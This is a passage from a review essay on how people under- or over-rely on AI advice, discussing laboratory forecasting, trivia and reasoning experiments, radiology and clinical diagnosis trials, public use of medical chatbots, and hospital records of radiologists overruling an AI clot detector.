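| Less | Less | −0.70 | −1.87 to +0.46 |

The averages fit the proposal because only the first group favours AI. That held when the researchers removed eight outlying results (+0.27) and when they kept only the better-conducted studies (+0.23). How analytical or emotional the tasks were did not predict appreciation. But every range in the table includes zero. If the effects follow a bell curve, about three in ten new studies in the most favourable group would find that people prefer humans, so the two conditions predict the result of any single experiment poorly.

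Qin and colleagues' two conditions, perceived capability and little need for personalisation, explain only part of the disagreement between Dietvorst and Logg. Personalisation can't explain the difference, because ranking states by airline passengers and ranking songs by popularity both need very little of it. Perceived capability can, because participants who watched the model err no longer had more confidence in it than in human judgement, and on Qin and colleagues' account people don't prefer a machine they consider only as capable as a human. The direct test would compare studies in which people had seen the adviser's results with studies in which they hadn't, but Qin and colleagues don't list this among the moderators they tested (features of a study that might change its result).

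A preference for humans is also not the same as under-trust. The meta-analysis covers experiments on robot waiters, machine-written news and moral dilemmas, where often nobody can say which adviser was right. MIT Sloan reports that the results were more favourable to AI when studies measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, so questionnaires may overstate how readily people will use AI.

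### Thinking too well of one's own answer

People can judge a machine accurately and still reject its advice because they overrate themselves. In Study 2, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how participants were paid. They paid some for every forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth, others for every forecast within 20, and the rest according to average error. People with the 20-percentile target were less likely to choose the model. They were about as confident in the model as everyone else (2.84 against 2.73), but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67). The looser target made their own forecasts feel good enough, though it also made the model's forecasts more likely to earn payment.

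He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found a similar pattern in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), where people answered logical-reasoning questions with an AI's advice. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. A remedy that only tells such people more about the AI does not correct their overestimate of themselves.

In an experiment by Kovach and colleagues, participants judged whether people in 160 photographs were over 21. They were right 61.8% of the time before seeing an AI's recommendation and 66.2% after, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. Always following the AI would have raised their accuracy by 14.5 percentage points, but it rose by only 4.4. Even after seeing the advice, 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI.

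At the end, Kovach and colleagues asked participants how often the AI had been right, a rare direct measurement of under-trust. They had told half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time. That half estimated 68.2% on average, and the other half estimated 67.0%. Both groups were furthest off about "under 21" recommendations, which were right 80% of the time. They estimated 62% and 58%. Telling people the AI's accuracy made little difference to how far they moved towards its advice, and there was no sign that people moved further in later rounds.

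Participants underestimated the AI's accuracy by eight or nine points, but that can't account for the whole shortfall, since an AI that is right 68% of the time would still beat the average participant. Thirty-two people never changed an answer in 160 rounds. They were right 61.1% of the time, no better than the rest, so greater skill doesn't explain why they kept their answers. They were slightly more confident in their first answers (78.5 out of 100, against 73.5 for the rest), but with so few people the difference could be chance.

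### Advice that looks too surprising to be right

Amanda Faulkner decided that her watch was faulty because its reading seemed impossible, but Kovach and colleagues' participants, on average, gave weight to an AI's answer even when it contradicted something they were nearly sure of. When they gave a person at most a 10% chance of being over 21 and the AI answered "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%.

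That change is larger than Bayes' rule supports. The AI gave this recommendation for about 83% of people over 21 and 30% of those under, so if its errors were independent of the participant's, the estimate should have risen only from 2.5% to about 7%. But the participants scored 62% on the task, so they had little reason to be 97.5% sure of any answer. A large change may have been a sensible response to learning that they had been overconfident.

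The final estimate still fell below 50%, so someone who had to act on it would treat the person as under 21, as before. A study that recorded only yes-or-no decisions would count the advice as ignored. There were hints that after participants largely disregarded a recommendation that contradicted a near-certain belief, they adjusted their estimates less on the next photograph, but this link almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

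A mistake that is obvious to the user can have a much stronger effect. In a trivia tournament with AI teammates, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. Its human teammates immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

### Trivia teams that knew when they didn't know

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament with 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, and 16 AI agents whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. On the questions where humans and AI worked together, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer for points.

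The teams used the advice very well. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. They would have scored 59.4% by picking one of the two AIs at random, and 77.6% by always picking a correct AI when there was one.

Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped (about 39 of 998 wrong first answers) and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right (about 11 of 666). The first answers add up to 1,664, although the paper reports 1,440 decisions. Both percentages understate the error rates because they include cases where the error was impossible. In at least 359 of the 666 cases, both AIs agreed with the team's correct answer, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Without those cases, the AIs misled the teams about 4% of the time.

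The rate of missed help needs a similar correction. The team's first answer was right 42.8% of the time, and the team or at least one AI had the right answer 81.2% of the time, so an AI could have corrected only about two-thirds of the wrong first answers. Teams missed nearly 6% of these chances, which is consistent with the paper's finding that they adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time.

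Six per cent is still far below the figure of about 70% that Schemmer and colleagues found among people judging hotel reviews, mainly because the quiz players usually knew when they were guessing. They were unsure of 820 of their 998 wrong answers, and they missed help on just 1.1% of those 820. They missed help on 16.9% of the wrong answers they were confident about.

Teams failed to switch to a correct AI answer at the highest rate when the other AI backed their own wrong answer. This happened in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%), and these 20 failures made up about half of all the misses. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but most of these rejections were wrong only in hindsight. The players saw two votes against one, and their own records suggest that staying with the majority was a good bet. When the two AIs disagreed and one of them supported the team, the team's answer was right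 at least 183 times and wrong at most 31 times.

Teams also had to decide whether to let an AI answer on its own in the buzzer rounds, without seeing what it was about to say. They could mute it for the rest of the game, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than the researchers estimate they would have with their AIs active throughout. Compared with the best possible timing, 73% of the muting decisions came late, after the AI had had time to lose points. Another 18% came early, and these were further from the best timing, by 9.8 questions on average in a game of 20. The ninth team, a strong one, muted so readily that it gave up points its AIs would have won.

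Teams still saw a muted AI's suggestions on the collaborative questions, so they could use those suggestions even if they distrusted the AI's decisions about when to buzz. When the two AIs disagreed, teams also got better at choosing between them, and the rate at which they picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

### Feedback and a high starting level of trust

The quiz players could learn from a running score. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested people who had no such score. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. Each person then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

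In the first four conversations, the model built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time with some participants and the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often people switched to its answer. In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant had been unsure of, and the model was right about half the time. In Experiment 3, with 420 people, it was about a question the participant had answered correctly with great confidence, so every switch was over-reliance. Experiment 3 also tested a one-line hint in place of the conversation.

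| Experiment and form of advice | Participants saw the right answer after each question? | Switched after an always-right record | Switched after an always-wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

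Participants who saw the right answers relied much more on the model if it had been right before, but its record made no reliable difference to those who didn't see them. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to the feedback conditions in Experiment 3, so the feedback must have caused the change. In Experiment 2, people without feedback rated the always-wrong model as being wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed it just as readily.

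Reliance on the language model started high, and experience mostly reduced it. In Experiment 4, the adviser was either a language model or another participant, and everyone got feedback. In the first conversations that began with a disagreement, people came to agree with the language model 83% of the time and with the human 50% of the time. The researchers did not tell people which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to the model guessed it was an AI.

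This looks like the reverse of algorithm aversion, but the later conversations show the pattern Dietvorst and colleagues described. When the language model was right only half the time, its success rate fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last. The rate for a human adviser with the same record went from 50% to 45%, and Jones and colleagues treat reliance on human advisers as flat. People reacted more strongly to the machine's errors, but its success rate started so high that it still finished ahead of the human adviser's.

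Participants clearly under-relied on the one-line hints. When the hint was always right and they saw the answer each time, they adopted the hint in about 32% of disagreements on the first trial. On the fourth trial, after seeing three correct hints out of three, they adopted it in about 28%. They had been confident and wrong on these questions, so they were overrating their own answers here too. In the matching condition with conversations instead of hints, the adoption rate rose from 74% on the first trial to 90% on the fourth, though that rise could have been chance.

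Conversation is a doubtful cure for this reluctance, because it also persuaded people of wrong answers. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who were about 50% confident at the start were almost equally easy to move towards a true or a false answer. At 90% confidence, a true answer had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, almost entirely because people who were confidently right became harder to persuade otherwise. People were therefore better at telling good advice from bad when they already knew something about the question and needed advice less.

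### How far short tasks with known answers can be trusted

These experiments are good at isolating causes because researchers randomly assign participants to conditions. They show that people use a model less after seeing it make errors, and that feedback leads people to base their reliance on the model's track record. Because researchers know the correct answers, they can separately count how often participants reject correct advice and accept wrong advice, which is rarely possible at work.

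Laboratory experiments are a poor guide to how common under-trust is, because the researchers decide how good the machine will be and which cases people see. Dietvorst and colleagues used models that beat the participants in every study, so the only serious error participants could make was to use the model too little. Jones and colleagues told a language model to argue for false answers, and they mainly found over-reliance. Neither result can be used to estimate how common under-trust is in an office or a hospital. The machines tested also go out of date quickly. GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in their first three experiments, is no longer available.

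In the forecasting and age-guessing tasks, participants had the same information as the machine, so they had no extra facts to justify rejecting its advice. Because professionals often do have extra facts, the same rejection rate at work would be weaker evidence of under-trust.

The stakes were small as well. Dietvorst and colleagues' laboratory participants could earn at most $10 and their online participants $1, while the age-guessing task offered a $6 bonus. This could bias the results in either direction, because people with little to lose may save effort by copying the machine or by keeping their first answer. None of the participants had to explain a bad decision to a patient or an employer, and fear of blame could push a professional towards the machine or away from it.

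The tasks were also too short to show whether trust recovers over months of use. Kovach and colleagues' participants finished in about 40 minutes, and a tournament session lasted about two hours. Where participants got feedback, it was immediate and unambiguous, whereas a doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis may not find out for months, or may never find out.

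## Experiments with doctors and the public using medical AI

Doctors have years of training and often know things about a patient that an AI doesn't, so they have better reasons to disagree with it than most of the laboratory participants had. Several research teams have given doctors or members of the public advice from an AI that outperforms them, but in the best-known experiments the advice improved people's results little or not at all. An experiment with radiologists shows that, at least for radiologists, this is not explained by people ignoring the advice.

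### How the chest X-ray experiment worked

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital system. For each possible abnormality, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

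The experiment had four conditions. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each abnormality.

Radiologists vary widely in skill, so every participant worked in all four conditions. One group of 159 read 60 patients each, 15 per condition, and never saw the same patient twice. A second group of 33, who worked for a Vietnamese hospital chain, read the same 60 patients in each of the four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of any patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings show how the same radiologist judged the same patient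 with and without the AI's prediction. Radiologists moved towards a prediction they could see but not towards one from an earlier session, so the two-week gap seems to have been long enough.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Outcomes are known only for some patients as a result, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai to assess all 324 patients from the X-ray and the history. They counted an abnormality as present if the average of the probabilities the specialists gave was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel. The main results held when the researchers used other standards, including one limited to cases on which the panel was clear.

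### Radiologists moved towards the AI but became no more accurate

The researchers prepared the radiologists by explaining how the AI worked, presenting evidence that an earlier version had matched or beaten Stanford radiologists, showing them 50 example cases and requiring everyone to pass a comprehension test. In the experiment itself, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

The radiologists did use the AI's predictions. When they could see the prediction, the average gap between their probability and the AI's was 18.3% smaller. If they had all moved the same fraction of the way toward the AI's probability, their weight of advice would have been about 0.18, which is low.

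Their accuracy did not improve, though. The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, so someone who gave a 70% chance to an abnormality that the panel judged present had an error of 30 points. The average error was 22 points, and seeing the AI's prediction didn't change it significantly. Seeing the clinical history reduced it by 4%, or a little under one point. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they used the AI.

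Agarwal and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no significant difference, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays for Stanford. However, no patient's treatment depended on their answers, and only hospital records can show whether radiologists behave the same way in routine practice.

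### Where the AI's predictions helped and where they did harm

Accuracy did not change on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI strongly predicted that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was near the middle of the scale. The AI also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure, and reduced it among those who had been confident, usually correctly, that there was no abnormality.

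Underweighting the AI can't explain the harm, because a person who only underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. The weights given earlier, 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologists' own, come from the best-fitting model. In that model, radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as separate from their own evidence, although both came from the same X-ray.

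This double counting is easiest to see in cases where the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%. Seeing these predictions raised the radiologists' estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. The doctor in the earlier example made the same mistake when she took an AI's 30% estimate as a warning.

The researchers then sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's prediction as entirely new evidence.

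| Effect on the radiologist's belief of treating the prediction as new evidence | Share of readings | Observed change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves it the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Moves it the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Moves it the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to about +0.2 points, which is why the average looked flat. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. This rules out a possibility the researchers considered, that radiologists only revise upwards, perhaps for fear of being blamed for a missed finding.

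Telling these radiologists to give the AI more weight would therefore be risky. It would increase the gains in the first row, but also the losses in the last row for as long as they kept counting the X-ray twice. Copying the AI's answer is different because it means setting one's own reading aside, and it would have made most of the participants more accurate.

### Underweighting without much distrust

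At the end of the experiment, only 16% of the radiologists said the AI was inaccurate and 13% said it was unlikely to help in clinical practice. Most seem to have thought it was reasonably good, yet they gave its evidence a weight of 0.26, less than a third of the weight they gave their own. This resembles the age-guessing experiment, in which telling people the AI's accuracy barely changed how much they revised their guesses. Agarwal and colleagues don't try to determine whether the radiologists had a mistaken view of the AI or an accurate one that they used badly.

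Overconfidence may partly explain why some radiologists don't benefit from AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists with a more accurate view of their own performance gained more from the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI on average, so if a hospital gave it to everyone, about half would improve and the rest would do the same or worse.

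### Why most cases went to the radiologist or the AI alone

Agarwal and colleagues also used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction should decide it. The answer depends on how the cost of a missed diagnosis compares with the cost of a radiologist's reading, which they set at $10. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should decide without seeing the AI's prediction.

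When the AI is confident that an abnormality is absent, it does better alone than radiologists who see its prediction. The prediction helps them, but they still do worse than the AI because they don't adjust their assessments enough to match it. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better than it does, and seeing its prediction makes them less accurate.

This result describes how radiologists combined evidence in one experiment, and it isn't a fixed limit on what radiologists and AI can do together. When the researchers repeated the calculation for an imaginary radiologist who combines the evidence correctly, many more cases went to the radiologist and the AI together. They suggest that training or experience might bring real radiologists closer to this. The researchers studied only one abnormality at a time. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew that the AI had passed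 on only the hard ones.

### Doctors with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone

Unlike CheXpert, which gives only a number, a chatbot can explain its reasoning and answer questions, so its advice might be easier to use well. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this in late 2023 with 50 US physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

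Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored each answer on its possible diagnoses (up to three), the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit is still possible. The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 alone three times, and its median score was 92%. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4, though the confidence interval was wide (2 to 30).

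The trial can't show how much of the gap between 76% and 92% came from doctors rejecting good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test why GPT-4's advantage disappeared. Doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They may also have asked poor questions and never received the suggestions. When GPT-4 worked alone, it got the full text of each case and a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds.

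The scoring may also explain some of the gap. A finding that a doctor left out earned no points, the same as a wrong one. A language model can produce a complete list of findings in seconds, but doctors with GPT-4 spent a median of just under nine minutes on each case, so they could reach the right diagnosis and still lose points for not writing down the evidence against the alternatives.

GPT-4 did help doctors answer open-ended questions about how to manage patients. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 physicians at the same three institutions, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only conventional sources. This result is evidence against a general reluctance to use the model's advice.

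### Members of the public with chatbots

The gap was much larger among people without medical training. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios, such as a persistent headache. Participants chose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant. Three groups discussed the scenario with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's.

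Doctors had agreed on the right answers in advance. A list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Participant's final answer included one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
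| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3% of the time on average, while participants with a chatbot were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The table separates two failures. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations. People rejecting correct advice cannot explain this 26-point drop, because it reflects conversations in which the models never named a relevant condition.

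Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the chatbot's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

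The second loss came after a correct suggestion appeared. Chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of final answers included one. So participants left the correct suggestion out of their final answer in at least half of the conversations where one appeared. This loss of 34 points is larger than the first and closer to under-reliance.

This result is still weak evidence of under-trust. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than someone choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Some may have doubted the right suggestion, but others may have overlooked it or had no way to tell it from the wrong ones. Being selective also lowered participants' scores under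 these rules, because someone who listed everything the chatbot mentioned would have been marked correct about 69% of the time.

A few participants seem to have trusted the chatbot for poor reasons. One explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a better method, holding back some details and then testing the chatbot's suggested conditions against them.

Bean and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did but well below the 95% the models achieved when given the full scenario. A conversation therefore loses useful information even when both sides are language models, and it loses much more with real users. The simulated results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

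### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

These two chatbot experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which are now well behind the best available. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but don't know whether users will benefit or the gap will grow. A model that asks for missing symptoms could reduce the first loss, but the second might persist if the model still offers several possibilities and leaves the user to choose.

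A recent trial found that a specialised AI tool improved doctors' diagnostic accuracy no more than ordinary search tools did. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises the ALLIANCE trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, in which 82 physicians at seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases using either Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic AI, or ordinary search tools. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with search tools. The AI users were faster, taking 94 seconds per case compared with 206 seconds for the others. We can't tell from these results whether doctors rejected correct answers or the tool gave few. A specialised tool may also not be the best AI available. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* reports a study in which general models such as Claude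 and Gemini did better than dedicated medical ones.

According to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, an analysis of 43 clinical trials found that doctors using AI during colonoscopies find more polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. One plausible reason is that a doctor can check the AI's suggestion immediately by looking at the spot it marks, whereas a radiologist who sees "30%" has nothing comparable to check.

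### Doctors who accepted most of the AI's corrections

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* counted how often clinicians accepted and rejected an AI's advice. The clinicians made a first diagnosis from images of the ear, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of those (79%). Of the accepted recommendations, 379 were correct and 16 were wrong.

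Clinicians were much less accurate when they rejected the AI's recommendation, with a correct final diagnosis in only 33 of 104 cases. In the other 71, either the AI was right or both the AI and the clinician were wrong, so clinicians rejected at most 71 correct recommendations.

| Clinicians | Disagreements with the AI | Share in which they accepted its answer | Correct final diagnoses after rejecting it |
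|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 76 | 66% | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84% | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 236 | 80% | 8 of 48 |

The professors rejected the AI most often, but when they did, they were correct no more often than the senior residents. The numbers are too small to rank those two groups. The junior residents did worst, with a correct diagnosis in about one of every six rejections.

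It isn't clear that the clinicians would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. They ended up right in 412 of the 499 disagreements. Always accepting would have given between 379 and 450 correct answers, depending on how many of the 71 uncertain cases the AI got right. If it was right in more than 33 of them, the rejections did more harm than good.

Overall, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the correct first diagnosis, so following bad advice can't explain the change. An acceptance rate calculated only from disagreements excludes these 33 cases.

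### When advice carries an AI label

Researchers can test whether doctors discount advice because it comes from a machine by varying only the stated source. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty in a randomised study rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from AI or from a specialist.

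In an earlier experiment, Gaube, Suresh, Raue and their colleagues gave doctors advice that human experts had written, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but physicians with less expertise in the task did not.

Doctors may discount AI mainly where they consider themselves the expert. The radiologists were judging advice about their own specialty, while an internal medicine doctor who asks for a consultation is usually looking for knowledge from outside their field. This would explain both results, as well as the professors' lower acceptance rate in the ear study. No single experiment has tested all three groups, so this is only a possible explanation.

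As in the laboratory studies that compared labels, doctors who treat both sources equally may still give both too little weight.

The public seems more wary. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment, people rated health advice from a human nurse as more credible and more worth following than advice from an AI. They also found counterintuitive advice less credible than intuitive advice, and the difference was larger when the risk was high. These findings suggest that someone like Amanda Faulkner, whose watch gave her a surprising reading about a serious illness, might be inclined to doubt it. However, the participants were only rating written advice, and in the trivia and reasoning experiments people's behaviour didn't always match their ratings.

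### When researchers planted errors in the advice

Doctors also accept wrong advice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Lahore, Pakistan. They gave 44 physicians a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each physician then worked through six written cases with an AI available. Half the physicians received accurate suggestions in all six cases, and the other half received suggestions with errors in three of them.

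In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of the connection between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test that was not in the physicians' case notes.

Physicians given the flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate advice. If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice and every case counted equally, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points each. All the physicians took the course, so the trial can't show whether it made them more careful. The comparison also doesn't show whether physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have without AI.

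Bihorac reports that in a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure and were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI than when they worked unaided. Gaube and colleagues likewise found that wrong advice made doctors less accurate, whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. Doubting AI in general may therefore do little to protect a doctor from a particular wrong answer.

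## Records of systems in everyday use

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the right answers, and participants' mistakes harmed no patients. Records from hospitals, courts and companies show what people do with a machine's advice when their decisions have consequences. But these records often lack the right answer, sometimes because overruling the machine prevented anyone from learning it.

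### Decisions that hide their own results

Suppose an algorithm recommends that a judge release a defendant until trial, and the judge detains him. A man in jail can't skip his court date or commit a burglary, so nobody learns whether the algorithm was right about him. If the judge instead releases someone the algorithm would have detained, the court finds out how he behaves. This is the selective labels problem again. Unlike the chest X-ray researchers, a court can't ask a panel of specialists for the right answer.

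The gap can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Suppose the algorithm would release 100 defendants. A judge releases 80 of them, of whom 12 (15%) miss court or commit an offence, and detains the other 20. Releasing all 100 would have produced a misconduct rate between 12%, if none of those 20 would have missed court or offended, and 32%, if all of them would have. The judge's records fit any rate in that range, so they can't show whether she improved on the algorithm. It isn't safe to assume that the 20 would have behaved like the 80, because she may have had good reasons for detaining them.

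Employers face the same difficulty, because they rarely see how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### Radiologists and AI-flagged lung clots

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied an AI system that checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. Eight sites in a large academic health system adopted it between August 2019 and July 2022. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024. Doctors ordered all the scans because they suspected a clot.

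The AI gives a yes-or-no answer. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a heat map over the suspicious area. For the typical radiologist, almost all alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so the AI worked mostly as a second reader. The table compares the AI's and radiologists' readings on the 53,880 scans with an AI prediction.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
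|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI found no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists and the AI agreed on 96.7% of scans, but this is weak evidence of how much the radiologists relied on the AI. The hospital didn't record what the radiologist would have concluded alone, and many of the flagged clots would have been obvious without help. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the hospital introduced the AI and 10.3% afterwards.

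In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, radiologists disagreed only 2–3% of the time throughout.

### Learning or growing over-reliance

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations for the fall. Radiologists may have seen how patients fared and learned that the AI's flags were usually right, in which case they had under-trusted it at first. They may have stopped checking the flags carefully, which would mean they were increasingly over-relying on the AI. The hospitals may also have encouraged agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and legal liability.

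The rejection rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose 88 of every 100 flags are right. Radiologists who reject 30 flags must be rejecting at least 18 correct ones. Radiologists who reject 12 could be rejecting all 12 wrong flags, or they could be rejecting 12 correct flags and accepting every wrong one.

Researchers would need an independent verdict on the flagged scans to tell these cases apart, and the study doesn't have one. Published accuracy figures don't help much. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% for AI of this kind. If 10% of scans show a clot, a system with those figures would flag about 21% of scans, and about 41% of its flags would be right. The system in this study flagged 10.7% of scans, so it must raise far fewer false alarms than the average system.

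Staff changes may account for some of the fall. The researchers counted years from the first rollout in 2019, although some sites joined much later. The average radiologist appears in the records after the rollout for the equivalent of only 1.7 years. The people reading scans in the second year were therefore not all the same as in the first.

The researchers describe death rates as roughly unchanged, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, a larger difference than chance would easily explain. The later period includes the Covid-19 pandemic, so the rise is poor evidence that the AI did harm, and the figures also can't show that accepting more flags was safe.

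### Why some radiologists rejected half the flags

Rejection rates also varied greatly among radiologists. In the first year, the 5% who rejected the AI's flags most often rejected about 65% of them or more. That threshold fell to about 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of flags to rejecting none.

Some of this spread is probably chance. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month after the AI arrived, which would include only about seven flagged clots a year. A radiologist with so few could reject half of them in a year when three or four flags were wrong, then reject none the next year, without changing their mind about the AI.

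Radiologists' years of experience didn't predict how often they rejected flags. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, but this difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.037), and the researchers compared several characteristics.

Radiologists' agreement with the AI varied with how often they moved the cursor over its image to inspect it. Those who inspected about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of flags. Agreement was 81% both among those who inspected 8% of alerts and among those who inspected 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group mostly bypassed the AI, while the 45% group looked closely and found reasons to disagree. If so, the two groups rejected flags at the same rate for different reasons, and a hospital that monitored only that rate would miss the difference.

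### What second scans reveal

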